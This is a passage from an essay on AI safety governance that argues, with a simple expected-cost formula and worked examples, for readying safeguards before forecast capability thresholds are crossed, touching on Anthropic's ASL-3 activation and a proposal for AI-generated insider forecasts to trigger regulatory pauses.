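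Repeated false alarms can also discredit the commitment, because staff may stop taking the warnings seriously and rivals may conclude that the thresholds are meaningless. Activating safeguards as a precaution can also make it unclear which promises apply. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 without deciding whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether this meant the company had technically not broken an earlier commitment. This matters because Anthropic's 2023 policy set further requirements for ASL-3 models, such as defining tests for the next level before training them.

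*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a broader criticism of plans that depend on prediction. It notes that experts disagree enormously about when AI will reach particular abilities, and that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. It recommends building capabilities that would be useful in many emergencies, without predicting when each will happen. This works well for general preparations such as emergency response, but it is less helpful for deciding when to spend heavily on a specific safeguard, because a developer can't build every expensive protection at once.

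The reply to the objection is that being late usually costs more than being early. Suppose each month that a safeguard is ready before the crossing costs cₑ, and each month that it is late costs cₗ on average. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the developer should aim for the date at which

P(threshold already crossed) = cₑ / (cₑ + cₗ)

If a month of delay is 19 times as bad as a month of unnecessary protection, the right-hand side is 1/20. The developer should then have the safeguard ready by the date when it thinks there is a 5% chance that the threshold has already been crossed.

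Suppose that date is month 23 and the middle of the forecast is month 30. With a lead time of 20 months, work starts in month 3. Now suppose the developer becomes less certain. The middle of the forecast is still month 30, but there is a 5% chance of a crossing before month 15. With the same lead time, work should have started five months ago, so greater uncertainty has strengthened the case for acting early. If finishing early were as bad as finishing late, the developer would aim for month 30 in both cases.

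A sensible policy of this kind will produce many false alarms. In the earlier example, starting a security upgrade early cost $20 million and avoided a possible loss of $400 million, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it exceeded 5%. A developer that acts on four separate warnings, each with a 25% chance of being right, spends $80 million and avoids an expected loss of $400 million, but on average three of the four warnings will look like mistakes. Publishing the probabilities beforehand, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did in 2025, would help outsiders distinguish a reasonable precaution from a bad forecast.

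Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using such probabilities as the trigger. Independent AI systems with access to developers' code and training records would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If an estimate was high, a regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing development until it fell. Abaluck would first test the systems against human forecasters on more common events, such as benchmark results and minor security failures. By his analysis, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but worse than the best human forecasters. Twelve months' warning would give a regulator time to order a pause, but a security upgrade that takes 20 months would have to start before the forecasts could signal a need for it.

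The argument for acting early has limits. If a developer can always justify a safeguard by imagining a large enough disaster, the forecast no longer affects the decision. The developer has to estimate the harm from acting too early and from acting too late, and state what evidence would lead it to wait. The argument is most convincing when the safeguard will probably be needed eventually, because then a false alarm only brings the spending forward. It is also stronger when the safeguard is easy to reverse, as Anthropic's filters were. It is weakest for measures that are expensive, hard to undo and specific to a danger that may never arrive, such as a data centre built around one theory of how an attack would happen.
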